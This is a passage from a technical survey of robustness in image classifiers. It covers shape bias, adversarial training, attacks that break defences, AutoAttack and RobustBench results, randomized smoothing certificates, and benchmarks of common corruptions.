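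shape score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. The score is the percentage of shape answers among those that match either shape or texture, so a network can score high without recognising most of the pictures. For example, 30 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 60 that match neither give a score of 75%.

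Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its score from 22% to 81%, so the preference for texture comes largely from the training pictures, not the network's design. Textures are reliable clues on ordinary ImageNet, where the BagNet limited to 9-pixel squares scored 70.0%. A BagNet of the same design scored only 10.0% when the researchers trained and tested it on the repainted photographs.

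Later work questions how well this test separates the two cues. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which the supposed texture includes recognisable outlines. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), the texture also carries colour, and the icons participants clicked to answer may have steered them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture only from the background substantially raised the shape scores of a broad range of 86 networks. Some of the gap between people and networks may therefore come from the images and the test procedure.

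### How far larger models closed the gaps

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. Models were more accurate than people on 12 of the sets. People were still more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and pictures whose texture and shape conflicted. The amount of training data mattered most, and some of the best models were trained on hundreds of millions of images. People again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, and might have done better with more time.

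Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. To measure this, Geirhos and colleagues calculated how often a person and a model were both right or both wrong, *o*, and how often this would happen by chance, *e*. The error consistency is (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). If each is right 80% of the time, *e* is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so an *o* of 0.84 gives a consistency of 0.5. Models had much lower consistency with people than people had with each other. On the 12 sets where models had overtaken people, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

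Among five versions of ResNet-50, those with stronger adversarial training preferred shape more strongly, which brought them closer to people, but they were less accurate under random distortions. Training a network to resist small designed changes evidently does not make it classify images as people do in general.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that models had overtaken people on some distortions, citing work from 2025. *GestaltBench* (2026) found a remaining gap when it tested whether models that answer in words can combine local cues into one large form. On the same 60 images, GPT-5.5 recognised 18.3%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3% and Qwen3.7-Plus 30.0%, while two people averaged 66.7%. Two people is a very small sample, but the average for all the human participants, over 120 images, was almost the same. On one type of image the best model beat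 people, 88.2% to 71.4%, but on another people scored 88.6% and the best model 17.5%. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5, and these may do better.

### Images that split robust networks

If robust networks respond to changes more as people do, they might also categorize images more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), using four adversarially trained ImageNet networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 42% to 62% at 4/255. For each of the six possible pairs of networks, they used an image generator to search for pictures that one network confidently labelled, say, "lion" and the other "race car".

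Eight categories give 56 ordered pairs of labels. For each pair, the team kept the three pictures on which the networks disagreed most strongly, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008. No perturbation budget applies, because the pictures are not altered photographs. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, choosing between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

| Source of the prediction | Pictures | Agreement with a participant's choice |
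|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Made to split it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | The same pictures | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Made to split two of the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on average | All 1,008 | 67.3% |
| One other participant, on average | All 1,008 | 81.3% |

In the first row, the average over the four networks has to be 50%, however good they are, because the two networks in a pair always give opposite answers and a person's label matches exactly one of them. A single network could still have done much better than the others, but none did. In a simulation, a network that classified as people do would have scored about 86%, despite the way the team selected the pictures. None of the four came close to that, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

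When Reznik and colleagues also took into account how confident people and networks were, they found a weak positive match for the two convolutional networks and no reliable one for the two transformers.

The 17 further networks give a fairer comparison because the researchers did not use them to make or select the pictures. These networks agreed with people well above chance, but 14 points less than people agreed with each other, and the more robust networks agreed with people no more than the rest did. But the researchers chose all the pictures to make robust networks disagree, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably much smaller.

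These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. A robust network can share enough features with people that changes designed using it affect them, yet still put many unusual images in different categories than people do. Adversarial training constrains a network's classifications only near its training photographs, and Reznik's pictures did not have to be near any of them.

### What "imperceptible" can mean

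Researchers often describe adversarial changes as imperceptible, sometimes meaning that people do not notice them at all. According to Elsayed and colleagues, the change to the panda was too small for an ordinary image file to store. Zhou and Firestone argue that people may be immune to such changes because of the limits of their eyes and screens, rather than how they classify objects, whereas a network receives the exact pixel values. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main reason, since networks also fail after changes of colour or pose that people see clearly and ignore.

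In other cases people notice the change but still give the right label, as they generally did with Elsayed's changes of 32 grey levels when they had enough time. Most robustness tests require only that people still give the right label, and Elsayed and colleagues point out that a change does not have to be invisible for an image to count as an adversarial example.

Small adversarial changes can also influence people slightly without changing the labels they give, as in Veerabadran's experiments, although the influence is far weaker than on networks. A researcher who looks at a few altered pictures would not detect this effect, because one person would have to make about 2,500 choices before a rate of 52% differed from guessing by two standard errors.

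## Training and certifying networks to resist small changes

A network can learn to resist small changes designed to fool it if its training images contain such changes. This method, called adversarial training, has outlasted nearly all other defenses, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images and requires far more computation than ordinary training.

### Training on the worst change

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most harmful version of each image within the budget:

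min over θ of the average, over training images (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, θ stands for the network's parameters, J for the loss and δ for the change to the image. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual loop in *Adversarial Training*. For each image, the program starts from a small initial change, runs the attack with the parameters frozen, and computes the loss on the altered image with its true label. It then adjusts the parameters before moving to the next image, so each attack targets the current network.

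In the attack experiments, the three-pixel classifier s = 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.35 labeled a cat picture "dog" after the worst change with ε = 0.05, which produced pixels of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.55 and a score of −0.15. The gradient of the loss on these altered pixels is −0.54 times the corresponding pixel for each weight and −0.54 for the constant. A training step that subtracts 0.2 times the gradient makes the weights 4.048, −5.952 and 2.059 and the constant −0.243. The weights keep their signs, so the same change is still the worst one, but the score after it is now 0.03 and the label stays "cat".

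More than half of that gain comes from the constant, which helps with every cat but hurts with every dog. When the training images include both classes, such gains largely cancel, so lasting robustness has to come from the weights. The worst change lowers a linear classifier's score for the correct class by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.05 × 12 = 0.6. A weight therefore raises the average worst-case score only if the two class averages for its pixel differ by more than 2ε. This is why adversarial training discards weak clues, including those that an accurate classifier needs according to Tsipras's theorem.

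End-to-end learning helps in training networks to resist small perturbations, because gradient updates can change the features as well as the final classifier. In a Fisher vector pipeline, the same procedure could adjust only the last linear stage, so the features would remain as sensitive to perturbations as before.

There is no known formula for the worst change to a deep network's input, so training uses an attack to approximate it, and a network trained on a weak attack can learn the wrong pattern. Goodfellow's team used FGSM for adversarial training in 2014. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet and made networks more robust to one-step attacks. Some of their networks classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, because FGSM uses the true label to compute its change and the networks had learned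 to infer the label from that change.

In 2017, Madry's team replaced the single-step attack used in training with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many steps. Their CIFAR-10 network had 87% accuracy on clean images and about 46% under a 20-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Ordinary networks score close to zero under such an attack. This was the first strong result to hold up under later testing, as AutoAttack, released in 2020, lowered the network's accuracy under attack only to 44%.

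Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the difference in units of one forward pass, the computation needed to label an image once. An ordinary training step takes about 3 units. Their adversarial step takes 27, about nine times as many: 1 for the unaltered image, 20 for ten attack steps, 2 for comparing the outputs on the unaltered and altered images, and 4 for the parameter update.

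### Defences that only blocked the attack

Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation. An early example was defensive distillation, which trained networks to be so confident that the gradient of the usual loss almost vanished. Carlini and Wagner defeated it in 2016 with an attack that instead used the raw class scores, which still had a usable gradient.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the images that fool the network as close to the originals as before. The three researchers broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partly.

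For example, suppose a defence rounds each pixel of the cat picture to the nearest tenth before classifying it. The pixels are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, so rounding removes tiny changes, the gradient is zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can keep the rounding when computing the label but ignore it when computing the gradient. This recovers the old direction, and with ε = 0.06 the pixels become 0.44, 0.46 and 0.54. They round to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a score of −0.75. Without rounding, the score would have been −0.27, so in this case the defence makes the attack more harmful.

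Other defences added a random step, such as resizing the image by a random amount, which makes any single gradient misleading. Attackers respond by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

After 2018, researchers proposing defences usually tested them with their own attacks, designed to take the defence into account, but these tests often failed to expose weaknesses. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from major conferences, although most had been tested this way. They concluded that an attack has to be designed for each defence, and that no fixed recipe is enough.

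The pattern has continued with diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to clean it before classification. The cleaning is meant to remove the attacker's change along with the noise. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues, who found that earlier tests had computed the gradient through the generator incorrectly and had tried too few random draws. After they fixed both errors, the defence collapsed, even when it took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. Given this history, the robust accuracy reported for a new defence is weak evidence until people other than its inventors have attacked the defence.

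### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that anyone could run without tuning as a minimum test of a defence. The attacks fail in different ways, so one may break a defence that another does not.

Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps automatically when progress stalls. The first uses the ordinary loss. The second uses a loss that stays the same when a network multiplies all its scores by a constant. If *z_y* is the correct class's score, *z₁* and *z₃* are the highest and third-highest scores, and *z_o* is the highest among the wrong classes, this loss is

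−(z_y − z_o) / (z₁ − z₃).

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, this loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it is the same for scores of 500, 300 and 100. At those larger scores, the ordinary loss would be so close to zero that a computer rounds its gradient to zero, which is roughly how defensive distillation stopped earlier attacks. The third attack searches for the nearest decision boundary, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, the Square Attack, uses no gradient, so it can expose a network that seems resistant only because it hides its gradient.

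Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended networks from other people's papers. According to Talluri, in all but one case they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten points.

The RobustBench leaderboard then made AutoAttack its standard test. The leaderboard excludes networks with zero gradients. It also excludes defences that use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for each image, since a fixed set of attacks can overestimate their robustness. These rules make the scores comparable, but they also mean the leaderboard mostly ranks forms of adversarial training.

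AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A later attack in Talluri's review was stronger than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models. Each leaderboard score also covers only one norm. In another study he reviews, Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attack types, each at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the worst combination of type and strength, the models did worse than random guessing.

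### The best results so far

In July 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry in Bunzel's VanillaBench study was MeanSparse, from 2024. It takes an adversarially trained network and replaces internal values close to their average with that average, which removes small variations. This creates flat regions where the gradient gives no direction, so part of its gain over similar networks might come from weakening the attack used to test it.

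The newest networks on the RobustBench leaderboard date from 2024, but other results have been published elsewhere. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a transformer with almost the same robust accuracy and a clean accuracy two points higher. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports results well above those on the leaderboard, achieved by training on captioned pictures from the web. All the figures in the table come from AutoAttack.

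| Benchmark and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry's network, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best leaderboard entry of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vision transformer, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
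| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Web-scale vision transformer, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report a slightly higher ImageNet figure of 71.54%, using computer-generated training images. Even at the same budget, a half-point difference would be too small to rank the two networks, because the web-scale result comes from 5,000 test images and has a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

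The web-scale network has about a billion parameters and processed more than five billion training samples. Full adversarial training on that scale would have required too much computation, so Wang and colleagues spent most of the run on small pictures with weak attacks and finished with a short phase of full-size pictures and three-step PGD. Training still took about 12 times as much computation as it did for the previous best network. It used only L∞ attacks, but the network also scored 70.4% against L2 changes of up to 2, so its robustness extends at least somewhat beyond the attacks it trained on.

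Robustness has improved greatly since 2018, but networks trained to resist small changes still misclassify a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and ordinary networks misclassify only 50 in 10,000 unaltered images.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually don't report the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design on clean images. Bunzel collected this figure for 184 of the 186 robust networks on RobustBench and calculated the average drop in clean accuracy for each benchmark.

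| Benchmark and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, direct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |

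Only 90 of the matches are direct. For the other 94 networks, nobody had published an ordinary result for the same design, so Bunzel used a related one. For example, the popular WideResNet-70-16 is matched with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The approximate matches raise the estimated loss by 3.5 points on CIFAR-100 and lower it slightly on CIFAR-10. A few of the direct ImageNet matches are also loose because the robust network has a modified first stage.

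Two other choices probably make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks trained on extra data, which would have helped an ordinary network too. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from original training recipes instead of newer, better ones. The size of the loss is uncertain by several points, but there is clearly a loss, since only two of the robust networks beat the ordinary networks they were matched with, each by less than half a point.

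MeanSparse gets 6.4% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, about 13 times as many as the best ordinary network. Whether these extra errors are acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the ordinary network gets 99.5% of clean pictures right and no attacked ones, while MeanSparse gets 93.6% of clean pictures and 75.28% of attacked ones right. MeanSparse then has the higher overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the pictures. If one successful attack would do great harm, MeanSparse could be worth using at a much lower attack rate.

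Robust training has been sacrificing less clean accuracy over time, at least on the main benchmarks. Robust ImageNet networks averaged 62.56% clean accuracy in 2019 and 77.35% in 2024. The web-scale network reaches 83.9%, which is higher than most ordinary networks from before 2020 but still seven points below the ImageNet record.

### How far more computing could go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how robust CIFAR-10 networks could become if people simply used more of everything. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on between 5 and 100 million generated pictures, and fitted the loss under attack to a formula:

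L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink toward zero as the network and dataset grow, leaving only E. The team estimated the constants from 40 training runs, one for each combination of eight network sizes and five dataset sizes, using pictures from one image generator. They also let B and E depend on how closely the generated pictures resembled real ones, and fitted this dependence to runs on three further sets of pictures.

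The formula was useful at ordinary scales. According to the formula, the previous record holder, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computing used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total computing, then scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% at extreme scales, even with perfect training pictures. Reaching human level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The team's largest run used a little over 10^21 operations, so the estimate extends the trend by a factor of up to a billion. It also assumes the same network design and training method, which may already be too pessimistic, because the transformer in the table has since beaten their best network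 by more than one percentage point. The estimate is a good argument against relying on scale alone, but it doesn't reliably predict when anyone will reach a given accuracy.

A limit near 90% raised the possibility that some attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. Three members of the team correctly labelled, on average, about 64% of the 2,629 test pictures that AutoAttack had altered so that their best network misclassified them. If people also correctly labelled every picture that the network did, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

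The team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because too few viewers could see the labelled object. Some were unclear, but in 39% of the invalid pictures most people gave the same wrong answer as the network, such as another animal where the label was "horse". Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

This is good evidence that a change of 8/255 can alter what a CIFAR-10 picture shows, at least when the attacker uses a robust network to design it. Yang's measurements had suggested otherwise, because training pictures of different classes were much further apart than that. The 90% figure is less certain. It comes from three researchers who knew the purpose of the test, and nobody had designed the changes to fool people directly. The researchers were about 25% less accurate on the attacked pictures than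 on the originals, which implies that they got more than a tenth of the originals wrong. The attacks therefore explain only part of the human errors, and small, blurry photographs explain some of the rest.

Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks sort unusual pictures differently from people, so agreement near the limit would not make the networks human-like in other respects.

### More data with and without adversarial training

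Generated images account for much of the recent progress on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in adversarial training while keeping the network and training length the same. Trained only on real images, their transformer reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. Using 90% generated images raised these to 94.40% and 73.77%.

Transformers do badly on small datasets, which exaggerates the improvement. Still, the result fits the theoretical argument by Schmidt's team that robustness takes more examples than accuracy does. The generator was itself trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, so the extra pictures added no new photographs. The original ones must therefore have contained information that adversarial training alone failed to use.

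Wang and colleagues separated the effect of extra data from the effect of longer training on ImageNet. They added about 12 million photographs from a larger version of ImageNet without changing the network or the total number of samples processed during training. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 54.7% to 56.1%. When they also trained the network for longer, by tripling the number of samples processed, accuracy rose to 58.3%.

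More data helps much less without adversarial training. In Zimmerli and colleagues' tests with visible disturbances, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 13.4-point fall in the attack success rate, compared with about 3 points for a tenfold increase in data. Even if the trend for data held, the success rate would reach zero only at about 4 × 10^17 images, tens of millions of times more than any model in the study had used. These tests also did not measure resistance to small worst-case changes, which CLIP lacked despite its huge training set.

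The team also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on pictures covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The network learned to handle new arrangements of the shapes but not new colours. Adversarial training in general seems to have the same weakness, since it protects best against changes like those in the training set.

### Randomized smoothing

Even if a network withstands every attack researchers try, a better attack may still succeed. A certificate rules this out for a single picture by proving that no change within a given distance can alter the label. For a linear classifier, the proof is the distance calculation behind DeepFool. In the three-pixel example, it shows that no L2 change smaller than about 0.06 can change the label from cat to dog. Deep networks need a less direct method.

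The most widely used one is randomized smoothing. Given any classifier *f*, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines the smoothed version as the class that *f* returns most often when random noise is added to the picture:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c

Each pixel value gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the smoothed label cannot change within an L2 distance of

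R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where p_A is the probability of the most common class, p_B is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. If p_B is unknown, it can be at most 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The proof works by finding the worst possible classifier. Suppose *f* calls 99% of the noisy copies "cat", and an attacker shifts the picture by a distance *d*, which shifts all the noisy copies equally. The shift does the most harm if everything that *f* does not call "cat" lies beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The share of "cat" answers then falls to Φ(2.326 − d/σ), the lowest possible for any classifier that starts at 99%. With σ = 0.5, the share is 91% after a shift of 0.5, 63% after a shift of 1 and 50% after a shift of 1.16.

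This argument does not depend on how *f* works inside, so it would apply equally to a support vector machine on Fisher vectors, provided that the machine could still recognise noisy pictures. Recognising them is difficult, because noise with σ = 0.5 shifts a typical pixel value by 128 of the 255 grey levels before clipping. Cohen's team trained their networks on noisy pictures. Later systems put a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise first. Diffusion purification also uses a diffusion model, but the guarantee for these later systems comes from the vote over noisy copies and does not depend on any attack failing.

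Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the program samples noisy copies and calculates a lower limit. If the network labels all of 1,000 copies "cat", p_A is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 1.23. If it labels all of 100,000 copies "cat", the radius is about 1.9. *LipNeXt* (2026) criticises the method for needing thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network to certify one picture, and for the small chance, usually below 0.1%, that the certificate is wrong.

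### Certified accuracy and its limits

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. On ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, Cohen's team reached 49% in 2019, and Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% in 2022 by combining a ready-made diffusion model with a ready-made classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports further gains on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The diffusion model slightly misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives pictures unlike those it learned from. The new method trains the classifier to tolerate these errors.

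A radius of 0.5 is small for a photograph. Spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, it changes each by a third of a grey level. At a radius of 2, the 2022 system certified only about 30% of pictures, while the web-scale network in the table kept 70.4% under AutoAttack. The gap shows how much accuracy people currently give up to have a proof, but because the networks differ, it doesn't show how far either figure is from its own network's true accuracy under perturbation.

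The choice of norm also matters. An L2 certificate would need a radius of 6.1 to cover every L∞ change of up to 4/255, or four grey levels, on an ImageNet picture. The radius of 1.16 from the example covers L∞ changes of only up to about three quarters of a grey level.

*LipNeXt* is one of a family of methods that avoid random sampling by building the network so that its scores cannot change faster than a known rate. If the correct class leads by 0.5, and the lead can shrink by at most 1 per unit of L2 distance, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the label. One run of the network is enough to establish this with certainty. However, the limits for separate layers multiply. Ten layers that could each double a change give a combined limit of 1,024, which is useless. Designers therefore have to keep each layer's limit close to 1, which restricts what the network can learn.

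Even a correct certificate covers only the changes it is defined for. Moving the camera by a few centimetres or covering a corner of the picture usually changes the image by more than any certified L2 radius. A certificate also guarantees only that the label will stay the same, so a wrong label can be certified. Users also have to trust the program that produced the certificate, and Talluri cites a test suite that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

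## Ordinary disturbances, printed attacks and deployed systems

Fog, motion blur and dirty lenses affect a car's image classifier far more often than attacks do. Attacking the classifier from the street is also harder than editing the image file, because the change has to work despite the effects of printing, distance, lighting and the camera.

### Noise, blur, weather and compression

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of ordinary disturbances. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including sensor noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. Networks tested on ImageNet-C should not have been trained on these corruptions.

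Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score uses AlexNet as a yardstick. For each corruption *c*, it divides the network's errors, added up over the five severities *s*, by AlexNet's:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

If AlexNet gets 80% of foggy pictures wrong on average and ResNet-50 gets 60% wrong, the ratio of their errors is 75%. The mean corruption error is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. In this example, ResNet-50's lower error in fog mostly reflects its lower error on clean pictures, which is 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Fog adds almost the same amount to both, 36.1 points for ResNet-50 and 36.5 for AlexNet. A second score, the relative mean corruption error, compares these increases.

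ResNet-50 scored 76.7% on the first score and 105.0% on the second. It made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures only because it made fewer errors in general. Larger networks were already doing better in 2019, and the best in the study, ResNeXt-101, scored 62.2% and 80.1%.

Scores have since improved a lot. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision transformer with seven billion parameters, trained on images without labels. A linear classifier on its features scores 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor. This score could be a plain error rate or a mean corruption error, which is measured relative to AlexNet's error. Since AlexNet's error cannot exceed 100%, the model misclassifies at most about a fifth of the corrupted images in either case, compared with 11.6% of clean ones.

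Small networks still lose much of their accuracy under strong noise. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that DeiT-S, a small vision transformer tested on 100 of the ImageNet classes, had an accuracy of 74.3% under the weakest Gaussian noise and 16.1% under the strongest. Switching from convolution to attention is evidently not enough to prevent this, and DINOv3's score is probably due to its size and training.

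In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models that answer in words and have between 4 and 30 billion parameters. They applied 49 kinds of change to the pictures in two sets of questions. On the more visual set, a mild "frosted glass" blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Resampling and stretching reduced scores by up to 34 points. Removing the picture altogether reduced them by between 44 and 51, so the worst distortions took away most of the benefit of having a picture.

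Turning pictures upside down hurt performance more than 39 of the 42 most severe graded corruptions. That result is harder to interpret, because flipping a picture may change the right answer to a question about what is at the top. The largest commercial models may also do better than the models tested.

### One-pixel shifts and neighbouring frames

Convolution and pooling are supposed to make a network tolerate small movements of the image. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested this with six networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, without searching for harmful shifts. They cropped each photograph in the usual way, then moved the crop diagonally by one pixel. Depending on the network, the top prediction changed for 5% to 14% of the photographs. When they shrank the photographs, placed them on a black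 background and moved them by one pixel, the top prediction changed for 11% to 29%.

This happens because most networks keep only some of the responses in a layer, such as every second one, to save computation. Suppose a filter detects a wheel and gives the responses 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0. Keeping the first, third and fifth values gives 0, 4, 0. If the wheel moves by one pixel, the responses become 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, and the kept values are all zero, so later layers no longer receive the filter's response to the wheel.

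Blurring before discarding values is the standard remedy in signal processing. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the blurred responses are 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 before the shift and 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 after it. The kept values add up to 2 in both cases. But if the next layer subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, the totals become 1 and 0, so the shift changes the result again. This is why blurring helped only partly in the experiments. When small pictures were placed on a background, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the answers.

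Training on randomly shifted crops does not solve the problem either. Azulay and Weiss found that shifts hardly affected networks when a photograph closely resembled the training images, typically a centred close-up. For unusual photographs, the top answer changed nearly 30% of the time. A network that discarded no responses was perfectly stable on CIFAR-10, but this approach requires too much computation for large images. Designed features such as scattering can have tolerance to shifts built in, though Azulay and Weiss warn that guaranteeing it for every picture may reduce accuracy on ordinary ones.

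The same instability appears in video. In one clip, an otter hardly moves between frames, yet the network's score for the correct class drops abruptly. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how often this happens using sequences of more than 30 slightly different images. As a picture gradually changed size, an 18-layer residual network's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Averaging predictions over several frames should remove much of this instability. *Lost in Translation* (2024) argues that modern networks are still sensitive to such small, realistic changes.

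### Designed and learned features under the same disturbances

Designed features would be worth keeping if they handled ordinary disturbances better. *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) compared HOG classifiers with a small convolutional network on 14 kinds of traffic sign, with both trained on clean images. The test covered 12 disturbances at five levels, with 3,334 images for each combination.

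Neither kind of feature was clearly better. Errors in video compression cut every method's accuracy by at least 30% even at the mildest level, and severe blur cut it by at least 27%. Darkening reduced accuracy by only a few per cent because the team normalised the images first. The methods differed most clearly under haze, where the network's accuracy stayed fairly steady while HOG's fell with each level. HOG's normalisation should correct for the contrast lost to haze, but the simulated haze also blurred the signs. The network had only two convolutional layers, so its results are weak evidence about modern networks.

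*Evaluation of LBP and Deep Texture Descriptors with a New Robustness Benchmark* (Liu, Fieguth and colleagues, 2016) compared many more features on close-up photographs of surfaces. Most of the designed features were local binary patterns, which record the neighbours that are brighter than each pixel and count how often each pattern occurs. The table gives accuracy on 68 textures, where guessing would score 1.5%.

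| Features | Gaussian noise | Blur | 15% of pixels black or white | 20% of pixels random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic local binary patterns | 8.4% | 16.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Median-based binary patterns (MRELBP) | 70.5% | 69.8% | 99.1% | 95.5% |
| Scattering | 31.3% | 53.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Fisher vectors on AlexNet features | 46.0% | 63.6% | 5.0% | 8.6% |
| Fisher vectors on VGG features | 71.5% | 83.6% | 5.2% | 9.5% |

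The best and worst results both come from designed features. Like HOG in a flat cell, basic binary patterns fail because a difference of one grey level can reverse a comparison. MRELBP compares local medians instead of single pixels. If nine neighbouring pixels have the value 50 and one of them turns white, their average rises to 73 but their median stays at 50.

The test pictures were disturbed copies of the training pictures, so the scores probably overstate accuracy on new photographs. Although MRELBP was robust, it scored only 44.9% on a varied set of clean web photographs of 47 types of texture, against 72.3% for Fisher vectors on VGG features.

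SIFT's performance also depends on the disturbance. *Descriptor Matching with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) found that features from an ImageNet-trained network matched points better than SIFT under every transformation except blur. According to *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), the network's higher layers work best at a certain sharpness, while SIFT's normalisation removes differences in edge strength. A network trained on blurred images was much less affected by blur.

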